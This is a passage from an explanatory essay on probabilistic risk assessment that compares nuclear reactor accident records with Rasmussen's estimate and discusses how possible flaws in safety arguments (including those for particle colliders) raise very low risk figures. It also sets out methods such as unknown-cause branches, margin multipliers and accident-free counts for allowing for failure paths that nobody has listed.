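A 4 per cent chance casts doubt on the estimate but does not refute it. The study's uncertainty factor of five would put the upper limit at one in 4,000 reactor-years, so the observed rate is just inside the range.

The gap between the estimate and the accident record has since narrowed slightly. At least 400 reactors have operated in most years since 2012, so the total had reached roughly 20,000 reactor-years by 2025, with no further core melt. The expected number of core melts is now about one, and the chance of three or more is about 8 per cent. The observed rate is about three times the predicted rate.

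Benjamin and colleagues also point out that two of the accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the predicted one. They conclude that the true risk in 1975 was between four and ten times the estimate. The higher figure is less reliable, because stopping a count soon after an accident tends to overstate the rate.

### Which accidents and which reactors?

The count of three treats Fukushima as one accident because a single earthquake and tsunami caused it. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) lists three damaged reactors there, which brings the total to five. There is a good case for counting all five, because Rasmussen's figure was a frequency per reactor. That gives one damaged reactor per 3,000 or so reactor-years by the end of 2012. The Poisson calculation has to use three because it assumes independent events,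 and the Fukushima reactors were not damaged independently.

Other choices change the rate even more. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) compares estimates published after Fukushima. One researcher counted 11 events and got a rate of one in 1,250 reactor-years. Another counted only the three major accidents and got about one in 5,000. The longer list includes an experimental reactor and cases in which only a small part of the core melted. Wheatley and colleagues exclude both, and call it misleading to count experimental plants.

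The estimate based on three accidents had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.000044 to 0.00062 a year. Rasmussen's figure, 0.00005 a year, is just inside the lower end.

It may also be unfair to test an American study on Soviet and Japanese reactors. Siu and colleagues count one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years of American operation. Rasmussen's rate predicts 0.19 accidents over that period, with about a 17 per cent chance of at least one. The American record alone is therefore only weak evidence against the estimate, and it supports the estimate just as weakly, because a single accident leaves a plausible range for the true rate of about 0.00001 to 0.0008 per reactor-year, a factor of 80.

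### The NRC's defence of PRA

Siu and colleagues wrote their report for the NRC after critics used such statistics to argue that PRAs understate the risk. The report's main objection is that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as "exchangeable", meaning identical in design and operating conditions. Core damage frequencies in recent PRAs of American plants range from one in 250,000 to one in 10,000 per year. A regulator can't use a worldwide average to determine which of these plants needs a better flood wall, or how much a new generator would help.

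This is a good reason to use PRA for decisions about a particular plant, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right on average. Estimates for different plants can all be too low by the same factor.

The other objection is that the accident record exaggerates today's risk, because owners made many improvements to their plants after Three Mile Island and in response to PRAs. That is a reasonable caution about predicting future accidents, but it does not support Rasmussen's estimate. If reactors became safer after 1979, those of 1975 were more dangerous than the average over the whole record, and his estimate was further off than that average suggests.

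Siu and colleagues also say that PRAs "do not make predictions". They compare a PRA to a calculation of the odds for two dice, which does not tell a gambler what the next roll will be. A single accident at one plant may be bad luck, but the combined record of many plants can be evidence against those plants' PRA estimates, just as enough rolls can show whether dice are fair. Siu and colleagues partly accept this, writing that a large gap between the statistics and the PRAs, together with knowledge of what caused the accidents, can prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

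Siu and colleagues report that recent PRAs of American plants average about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the same as Rasmussen's estimate. They call the similarity largely coincidental, because his team did not calculate the contribution of earthquakes, fires inside the plant or other external events, and the recent studies do. In the mid-1990s, studies that included these hazards averaged about one in 10,000, twice his figure. This comparison, which does not depend on counting accidents, supports the view that his estimate was too low.

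### Omission, underestimate or bad luck

The causes of the three accidents are more informative about completeness than their number. Benjamin and colleagues write that Three Mile Island led to a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment. Rasmussen's team had not included this weakness when estimating the chance that emergency cooling water would fail to arrive. At Chernobyl the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover.

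Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as a known risk. By that count, known risks have caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted rate of one in 20,000. They acknowledge that others call Fukushima an underestimated risk, but reply that a single accident of this type could have been a very rare event that happened by chance.

The thesis *Evaluation of Epistemic Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk Assessments* finds support for all three explanations of Fukushima. The plant's PRA omitted the combination of an earthquake and a tsunami as an initiating event. It also underestimated how high a tsunami could be, and treated the chance of several emergency generators failing at once as negligible, although flooding disabled 12 of the 13. Yet the thesis concludes that the accident could lie within the uncertainty range that the PRA gave beforehand.

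Flooding, like fire before Browns Ferry, was a known danger, but the analysts had not modelled this particular sequence. In a comparison with Rasmussen's study, Fukushima looks more like an omission than a known risk, because his team did not quantify the risk of accidents that begin outside the plant. If Fukushima is counted as an omission, all three core melts involved something missing from his calculation, and the close match with "known risks" disappears.

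Near misses provide more evidence than three accidents. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that US plants' own PRAs missed 30 per cent of the significant accident precursors between 2000 and 2010, which are events that could have led to core damage if other safeguards had also failed. If the missed precursors were as dangerous on average as the others, the PRAs covered 70 per cent of the risk and the true total was about 1.4 times the estimate. If a few of the missed ones were much more dangerous, the error was larger.

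Luck also affects which events enter the accident record. The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres away, but all four reactors there escaped core damage. Wheatley and colleagues credit outstanding work by the staff and some luck, since one of the external power lines survived.

### Estimates that proved too high

Overestimated risks are harder to find because accidents that don't happen are not investigated. In one example from nuclear power, Siu and colleagues report that early PRAs relied on expert judgement for how often initiating events occurred, and operating records later showed that these estimates were too high. Component failure rates in PRAs have generally agreed with experience. The parts of a PRA that analysts can check have therefore been roughly right or too cautious. This is consistent with the accident record, because the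 accidents came largely from human actions, shared causes and external events, for which there were few data.

A study for the Apollo programme greatly overestimated the risk of failure. NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. Haggai Cohen, a senior NASA engineer at the time, recalled in IEEE Spectrum that the answer was "less than 5 percent". NASA succeeded in six of seven attempts, and the crew of the failed attempt, Apollo 13, also returned alive. If the chance of success had been 5 per cent on each attempt, six or more successes would have had a probability of about one in ten million. NASA may have improved the design after the study, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

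According to Cohen, NASA's head ended the work, fearing that the figure could do "irreparable harm" if it became public. NASA then avoided numerical risk assessment for years. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* argues that this decision led to an unnecessarily risky Shuttle design. A PRA during the design stage might have drawn attention to the boosters, but only if NASA had been willing to believe it. Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 was available to the Air Force in 1983, but in 1985 NASA was still using 1 in 100,000 for the failure that destroyed Challenger.

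## How far an estimate can be trusted when the analysis itself may be wrong

Accident records show that past analyses were sometimes badly wrong, but the owner of a new plant has to decide how far to trust an estimate before the plant has any record. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should simply adopt that figure, because it is the chance of a catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake they haven't noticed.

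If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The experts have estimated only P(X given A). For the rest, Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid and has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed. They also suppose that if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only one chance in 1,000 of happening. Then

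P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the argument would be a much better explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck. The same is true when experts call a catastrophe impossible, because they have shown only that P(X given A) is zero.

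The correction matters only for very low estimates. An extra 0.001 percentage points makes no practical difference to a risk of 10 per cent, but it doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent.

To judge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. In a large biomedical database, the rate was about 6 in 100,000. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They regard this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Retraction rates are only a rough guide to any particular safety argument. A reader commenting on the blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) points out that several simple, independent arguments can deserve more confidence than an average physics paper, which may depend on unreliable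 measurements or fragile reasoning.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is the physics of gravity. The model applies the theory to this asteroid, with its position and speed and a decision about which other planets to include. The calculations then turn the model into a probability. If mistakes in calculation have nothing to do with the quality of the theory or the model,

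P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity is adequate for predicting the paths of many asteroids, although it is not exactly right. If an analysis has a 1 per cent chance of an inadequate theory, a 5 per cent chance of an inadequate model and a 2 per cent chance of a wrong calculation, the chance of at least one flaw is about 8 per cent.

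Even simple calculations go wrong quite often. Studies suggest that hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess. Errors can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. A bug in a widely used Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it caused failures only on very large lists.

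Ord and colleagues use the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as an example of a bad model. The designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the theory, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. For a bad theory, Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin calculated how long the planet had taken to cool without allowing for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

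Both mistakes were omissions. In a PRA, missing a failure path is usually a fault in the model, because a flooded basement or a burning cable is consistent with accepted theory. Missing a path that depended on an undiscovered physical effect would be a failure of theory, like Kelvin's. Losing an important cut set to truncation is a failure of calculation.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

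Ord and colleagues tested their argument on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of itself.

The usual argument that colliders are safe is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon and elsewhere for billions of years without destroying anything. This argument may not hold for strangelets, because one made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the Moon harmlessly, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

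Dar, De Rujula and a colleague addressed this problem in 1999 by estimating how many strangelets cosmic rays would produce when they collided in open space. Magnetic fields would slow the strangelets, and forming stars would absorb them. If strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy those stars, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how many dangerous strangelets could exist. They calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

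By Ord and colleagues' count, that argument needs around 30 steps. If each has one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ = 0.003,

or 0.3 per cent. They say this "would easily overshadow the risk estimate". The comparison is a little too quick, because 0.3 per cent is the chance of a mistake and two in a billion is a limit on the chance of a disaster. What has to be compared with the two in a billion is 0.003 multiplied by the chance of a disaster if there is a mistake. The possible mistake dominates unless that chance is below about one in 1.5 million.

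In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. It treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it is. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this effect and concluded that the risk from colliders was less than one in a trillion per year.

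This example supports Ord and colleagues on how easily experts miss a flaw in an important safety argument. But the repaired argument led to the same conclusion as the flawed one, so it also shows that a flaw in a safety argument need not mean danger. (The repair has possible flaws of its own, since it relies on a complicated model of how often planets form.)

The debate then moved to black holes and a larger collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the safety argument changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC could under certain assumptions. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking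 radiation, which nobody had observed. The next year a pioneer of the theory questioned whether it was right, and CERN commissioned a new argument, which appeared in 2008.

Johnson thinks this history could be evidence that the physicists were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached, and he quotes a CERN physicist who called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". But we would also expect the same history if the collider was safe and each round of criticism led to a better explanation. Either way, one argument proved mistaken and another came into doubt within five years, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw looks optimistic for arguments of this kind.

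### The lower limit at the example plant

The same formula works for accident frequencies. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the example plant's list omits a path that leads to an accident 0.01 times a year. If it does, the true total is 0.0101, and if it doesn't, the reported 0.0001 is right. The average is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.0101 = 0.0006 a year,

six times the reported figure, even though the list is probably complete. Of this, 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 comes from the possible omission, and improving the listed paths does not reduce it:

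| Listed paths | Reported total per year | Estimate allowing for the possible omission |
|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Ten times rarer | 0.00001 | 0.00051 |
| A hundred times rarer | 0.000001 | 0.000501 |
| Eliminated | 0 | 0.0005 |

A known omission sets a similar limit, but in this case nobody knows whether the missed path exists. An owner who claims one accident in a million years also implicitly claims that the chance of such an omission is below one in 10,000.

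The plant's accident rate is either 0.0001 or 0.0101, and the average of 0.0006 is what the owner should expect given what they know. A hundred plants of the same design would all share any missing path, so together they would have either about one accident a century or about 101. The average of six is useful for deciding how much to spend on safety, but it would be a poor forecast of the number of accidents.

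To get below 0.0005, the owner needs evidence that the path does not exist, or a safeguard that would work against it if it does. Operating without an accident lowers the limit, but slowly. A path of 0.01 a year has a 74 per cent chance of causing no accident in 30 years, so 30 years without one lowers the chance that the path exists from 5 to about 3.8 per cent, and the limit to 0.00038. If ten identical plants have each run for 30 years without an accident, the limit falls to about 0.00003.

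### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the general form of this reasoning in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010). Suppose a computer model of an election gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, which is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it also has to allow for a bug in the program, a political scientist's mistake, or a staff member swapping the candidates' names when publishing the result.

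Suppose an election model gives the challenger a one in a billion chance of winning. Someone who distrusts the model should move their estimate back towards what they would have believed without it, which is 50 per cent if they know nothing else about the election. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is worthless, the challenger's chance of winning rises to about 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200.

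Doubt about whether an argument is sound limits how far it can change a belief. According to Alexander, if you are only 99 per cent sure that an argument is sound, it can make a disaster seem at most about a hundred times less likely than before, however small a probability it gives. He was responding to people who had used the cosmic-ray argument to put the chance of the LHC destroying the world as low as one in 10²⁵.

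His most extreme example comes from a creationist who calculated that the odds against a living cell assembling itself by chance were 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic may well be right, but the calculation assumes that without a creator, all the parts would have had to come together at random at once. It doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is false.

Some tiny probabilities are trustworthy. If a billion people enter a lottery, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about how the lottery works don't raise it much, because even if the draw is rigged, there is no more reason to think it was rigged for Bob than for anyone else. One in a billion is the estimate an uninformed person would start with. The example plant's 0.0001 is more like the election forecast, because the analyst reached it by multiplying many estimates together, and someone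 who stopped trusting that calculation would have no reason to keep the figure.

### Objections and replies

Doubt about the analysis should raise a very low estimate, even though a hidden mistake could have made it either too high or too low. Ord and colleagues point out that when P(X given A) is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. The estimate therefore has far more room to rise than to fall, which is also why errors on different paths don't cancel evenly. For an estimate near 100 per cent, doubt should lower it instead. This argument gives the direction of the correction but not its size.

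Another objection is that the situation is hopeless because any new argument for safety might also be flawed. Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt always remains, but say that a second, independent argument reduces it and that the remaining doubt is acceptable if it is small enough for the stakes. This is right in principle, since no engineer expects zero risk, but in practice it depends on whether the second argument really is independent.

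Critics also worry that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The reply is that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so there is no more reason to fear dropping it than not dropping it. This is less helpful when somebody has proposed a mechanism for disaster that most experts consider far-fetched, because Ord and colleagues don't explain how plausible the mechanism must be before there is more reason to fear doing the experiment than not doing it. Not doing an experiment can also be dangerous, and Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, defends the LHC partly on the ground that investigating how the world works is far safer than not investigating it.

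A valid formula gives wrong answers when people put the wrong numbers into it. Ord and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say their method could lead to wrong conclusions only if decision theory itself were flawed.

Finally, the argument applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake. They answer with a calculation. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take the original one in a billion at face value. The combined estimate is still

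0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or one in ten million, a hundred times the original. So a reader who doubts the whole approach still can't ignore it. But the calculation takes for granted that if the approach is right, one in a million is the right answer. A reader could accept every line of the algebra and still reject that figure, because it depends on the value they chose for P(X given not A).

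### The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues simply assumed a value of one in 1,000 for P(X given not A) in their example. The result depends almost entirely on it. With a reported risk of one in a billion and one chance in 1,000 of a flaw:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
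| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

They admit that "we really have very little idea" what P(X given not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, should be for the LHC, so they calculate how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The destruction of the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of destruction must be below about 0.00000015. If the chance of a flaw in the safety report is one in 10,000, P(X given not A) must be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantial argument.

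That puts the whole burden of proof on the people who think the risk is low. A value above 0.15 per cent needs an argument too, and it is high for an event that would require several speculative ideas about physics to be true together. The estimate also depends on what counts as a flaw. A 30-step argument may well contain a mistake, but most mistakes would leave its conclusion intact. If any mistake makes A false, P(not A) is high and P(X given not A) is low, whereas if only mistakes that hide a real danger count, P(not A) is low and P(X given not A) is high. An analyst who takes P(not A) from the rate of all mistakes and P(X given not A) from the rare disastrous ones will greatly exaggerate the risk.

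A writer using the name komponisto goes further in *Advancing Certainty*, arguing that doubt about a model needs reasons just as the model does. In komponisto's view, "science has been wrong before" is not enough, because scientists can find Kelvin's mistake and stop making it. The demand for reasons is fair, though hard to meet with numbers for the LHC. But learning from Kelvin protects physicists only from errors they know about, and he could not have allowed for radioactivity before its discovery. There are also specific reasons to doubt a PRA, since earlier analysts repeatedly left out shared causes of failure, external hazards and harmful actions by operators.

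Crease rejects such figures altogether. He distinguishes probabilities based on sound principles and observed frequencies, as with coin tosses, from subjective ones based on unchecked assumptions, and calls it folly to act on the subjective kind. He is right that ignorance alone is not evidence of danger, but his rule would also exclude the reassuring figure of two in a billion, which does not come from observed frequencies.

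*The Prediction Hierarchy* (RobinZ, 2010) recommends keeping a simpler estimate as a backup. An engineer designing a heat sink, which draws heat away from electronics, might run a detailed computer simulation and also do a short calculation with wider error bars. General knowledge of how heat sinks perform is a further backup if that calculation is wrong too. The backup estimate then provides P(X given not A), the probability of the event if the main analysis is wrong.

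A common mistake is to treat the probability that an analysis is wrong as the probability of the event it estimates. Suppose a lottery ticket costs a dollar and has one chance in 40 million of winning a million dollars. Someone who is only 99.99 per cent sure of their arithmetic might conclude that the ticket has a 0.01 per cent chance of winning and is worth 100 dollars. They have assumed that the ticket is certain to win if their arithmetic is wrong. The sensible fallback is the general knowledge that lottery tickets almost never win.

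Reverting entirely to the simpler estimate is sometimes wrong. Ord commented under the post that someone who learns of a mistake in a minor correction to a calculation can still have some confidence in the result.

Nuclear power has a good backup, because reactors have a record of about one core-melt accident in 5,000 reactor-years, or 0.0002 a year. Suppose a PRA gives a new reactor a core damage frequency of one in a million, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is worthless. Falling back on the record in that case gives

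0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.00002 a year,

about 20 times the reported figure. The owner can argue about whether 10 per cent is fair, or whether a modern design should be compared with older reactors, but the answer no longer depends on a number that somebody made up.

Colliders have nothing comparable. RobinZ suggests comparing the LHC with nuclear energy, which has only a small chance of causing planetary-scale devastation, but another comparison could give a very different figure. Physicists also cannot rely on the record of earlier experiments not destroying the Earth, because Tegmark and Bostrom's objection applies to that record too. The formula therefore gives useful corrections for reactors and rockets, but for colliders it mostly shows that nobody knows enough to justify a figure of two in a billion.

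### Adding an independent argument

A second argument reduces the risk that remains if the first is flawed. Suppose two arguments each put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and each has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if every argument relied on is flawed. With one argument, the overall estimate is about one in a million. With both, it falls to about two in a billion if the flaws are independent, because both arguments are then flawed only one time in a million. But if the second argument is flawed in one out of ten cases where the first is, the estimate is about one in ten million.

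According to Ord and colleagues, Giddings and Mangano's 2008 paper on black holes at the LHC gives a series of arguments for safety, each covering the case where the previous one fails. The first is that several theories predict that small black holes decay quickly. If they don't decay, they should keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then stop inside planets and stars instead of flying through, so the survival of those bodies would be evidence of safety. If black holes neither decay nor stay charged, some would grow too slowly to consume the Earth during its natural lifetime. Any that grew faster would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

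Each stage is meant to work even if the one before it is wrong, so Ord and colleagues consider the combination significantly stronger than its parts. They still did not want it treated as final. The stages share authors and much of their physics. Johnson adds that all five members of the group that reviewed the LHC's safety worked in CERN's theory division, and that one of them had co-written the paper the group mainly relied on.

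Repeated checks can also all miss the same fault. In 2007 a magnet unit for the LHC exploded during a test because of a design fault. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, said his staff had overlooked "some very simple balance of forces" in the design and in four engineering reviews. If each review had independently had a 10 per cent chance of missing the fault, the chance of all four missing it would have been only 1 in 10,000.

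Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and make the estimate using different theories and models. They also suggest a "red" team that tries to show a disaster is possible, while a "blue" team makes an objective assessment. The red team's members are less likely to share the blue team's blind spots, because they succeed by finding a problem.

Suppose a second team searches for missing paths at the example plant and finds none. If the team had an 80 per cent chance of finding the 0.01-a-year path if it existed, the chance that the path exists falls from 5 to about 1 per cent, and the lower limit on the estimate falls from 0.0005 to about 0.0001. If the team had only a 20 per cent chance of finding it because they used the same drawings and methods as the first team, the limit is still about 0.0004.

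## Ways to allow for failure paths nobody has listed

No matter how many teams search a plant for missing failure paths, they may all miss the same one. Leaving that possibility out of a PRA amounts to setting its probability to zero, which Everett and Dezfuli call "the most optimistic assumption possible". Analysts can instead estimate the probability from expert belief, the history of similar systems or operating records. Regulators mostly don't estimate it, but require precautions that should work whatever causes the accident.

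### A branch for unknown causes

There is no failure data for the "unknown failure causes" branch that Everett and Dezfuli add to the fault tree, so they work out its probability from what engineers already believe about how often the whole system fails. Engineers usually have such a belief even about a new design, because most designs develop from older ones. For example, the best rockets have historically failed about once in 200 launches, so engineers have good reason to doubt that a new one will fail less often than once in 500 launches.

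If the known and unknown causes are independent, then

P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) ÷ (1 − P(known))

Suppose engineers believe that a new rocket has a 0.3 chance of failing, and a PRA of the known causes gives 0.1. The unknown causes then have a probability of

(0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.22.

This is slightly more than the difference of 0.2, because both kinds of cause will sometimes occur on the same launch, which counts as only one failure. For accidents as rare as those at the example plant, the overlap is negligible, so subtraction gives the same answer.

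The analyst can add a branch for unknown failures at every level of the tree where engineers can at least roughly estimate the total failure probability. Suppose the PRA of another rocket gives its engine a failure probability of 0.01 and its new heat shield 0.005. Engineers who have used the engine for years estimate its total at 0.012, but they estimate the heat shield's at 0.03. The unknown branch is then about 0.002 for the engine and 0.025 for the heat shield. The heat shield is therefore the larger risk, although the PRA alone ranks it second, and the owner has a reason to spend more on testing it.

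The two inputs can contradict each other. If the PRA gives 0.4 but engineers believe the total is 0.3, the formula produces a negative probability, so at least one figure must be wrong. Everett and Dezfuli reduce this problem by using a range of values for each input. With ranges averaging 0.1 for the PRA and 0.3 for the total, their simulation gave an average of 0.23 for the unknown causes. They assumed for this calculation that the known and unknown risks are high or low together, as they might be if both depend mainly on how well the organization manages safety, and they left the general case unsolved.

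### Does the method only return the belief?

In this simple version, combining the known 0.1 with the unknown 0.22 gives a total of 0.3, which is what the engineers believed at the start. The PRA has only divided that figure into two parts. If the owner halves the known risk to 0.05, the formula raises the unknown part to 0.26 and the total stays at 0.3. The repair appears to have achieved nothing unless the engineers also revise their belief about the total.

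Everett and Dezfuli therefore use Bayes' rule to let the PRA change the belief. For this they put a figure on the PRA's completeness:

completeness factor = P(known) ÷ P(total)

Nobody knows its value for a particular PRA, so the analyst enters a range for it as well.

To simplify, suppose the owner of the example plant thinks the true total is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.001 a year, and the PRA then gives 0.0001. The analysis covers either all of the risk or a tenth of it. If the owner believes that analyses of this kind are three times as likely to cover a tenth as to cover everything, the probability of the higher total rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the average estimate is 0.000775 a year. If the owner believes they are three times as likely to cover everything, the probability falls to 25 per cent and the average is 0.000325.

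The answer therefore depends on the PRA's result and a belief about PRAs in general, as well as the original belief about the total. But neither belief is based on the plant itself. In their example, Everett and Dezfuli gave the completeness factor an average of 0.3. With a known risk of 0.1, that implies a total of about 0.33, close to the total of 0.3 they had assumed separately. The example therefore can't show what happens when the two beliefs disagree.

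Their calculation also treats the PRA's range of values as if it were 100 independent measurements. This makes the known risk look roughly ten times more precise than the PRA's range indicates, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. The range expresses one team's uncertainty, so drawing more values from it adds no evidence.

The method is still better than entering zero if the beliefs are based on a reasonable history, as they are for rockets. It also makes the analyst state how complete the analysis is, so that others can dispute the figure.

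### Multiplying by a margin

A simpler method is to multiply the calculated risk by a factor based on how similar systems turned out. Benjamin and colleagues point out that NASA already does something similar for money and weight by routinely requiring its contractors to hold reserves. Its projects need them, since the Shuttle programme cost 4.6 times its original estimate and the Hubble telescope 3.3 times. In 2014, NASA's safety advisers asked for a "healthy margin" in risk estimates too.

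Benjamin and colleagues derived their factors mainly from the Shuttle and launch records. They express each one as a "margin ratio", the extra risk from unknown and underestimated causes divided by the known risk. The multiplier on the known risk is therefore the ratio plus one.

| Margin ratio | Multiply known risk by | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Mature rockets |
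| About 1 | 2 | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | 3 | Moderate time pressure and safety no higher a priority than cost; or new technology under significant time pressure, but with safety first | Atlas; the Shuttle if it had started with the improvements made after Columbia |
| About 4 | 5 | New technology or tightly connected parts, significant time pressure, safety no higher a priority than cost or schedule | Shuttle |
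| Up to 9 | Up to 10 | The same under extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soyuz and Molniya |

Suppose NASA will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a new spacecraft on its first flight, and the spacecraft belongs in the row with a multiplier of five. The PRA's estimate of that risk must then be 1 in 500 or lower. The multipliers apply only to a full PRA. They do not make up for a large risk that the analyst has knowingly left out, such as collisions with space debris.

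The margin shrinks as engineers find and fix the causes of failures. The finding that total risk halves after about 40 flights fits the table fairly well. If the known risk stays the same, a rocket whose total risk starts at ten times its known risk would be at five times after 40 flights and about 1.1 times after 125. This decline can be too slow for a crewed vehicle, since the Shuttle lost its first crew well before its fortieth flight.

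Choosing the right row is difficult. Benjamin and colleagues classified past programmes knowing how they had turned out, but the manager of a new programme has to judge in advance whether schedule pressure is "moderate" or "extreme", and few managers will admit to putting schedule ahead of safety. Moving one row can double the estimate. Each factor is also based on few systems, although figures for other equipment fall in the same range. The researchers estimate a multiplier of about six for some hydro-mechanical devices and about three for army systems such as helicopters and radar.

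Even for an owner who picks the right row, multiplication has another weakness, which is that the allowance for unlisted paths shrinks when the listed ones become rarer. Suppose the owner of the example plant with the missing eleventh path uses a factor of five. The estimate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 a year, about half the true 0.0011. If the owner then makes the ten listed paths ten times rarer, the multiplied estimate falls to 0.00005, but the true total is 0.00101, about 20 times higher.

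Benjamin and colleagues defend using a ratio because repairs often protect against dangers other than the one that prompted them. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from space debris. They accept that the argument fails for narrow repairs. An owner should therefore reduce the margin along with the known risk only after repairs that improve safety more generally. After a narrow repair, it would be safer to keep the extra 0.0004 a year as a fixed amount.

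### Counting years without an accident

An operating record includes accidents from every path, whether or not anyone listed it. If a system has a probability p of failing on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

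Statisticians call the result a 95 per cent upper limit. After 300 successful tests of a safeguard, for example, the limit is 0.01.

The same formula works for years of operation. To support a claim of 0.0001 accidents a year, an owner needs about 30,000 accident-free plant-years, or 300 years at each of a hundred plants. NASA had only 24 successful Shuttle flights before Challenger, so the limit on the risk was about 1 in 8 per flight. That record was consistent with the 1 in 10 that Hamlin later calculated.

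If accidents have occurred, the limit is higher. For the world's reactors, with roughly 20,000 reactor-years by 2025, it would be:

| Core-melt accidents | 95 per cent upper limit | For 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 ÷ n | 0.00015 a year |
| One | 4.7 ÷ n | 0.00024 |
| Two | 6.3 ÷ n | 0.00031 |
| Three | 7.8 ÷ n | 0.00039 |

The actual number is three, so the record supports a limit of about 0.0004 a year. Starting the count after Fukushima leaves about 5,000 reactor-years without a melt and gives a higher limit, 0.0006. That starting point would also be unfair, since it would be chosen to leave out the accidents.

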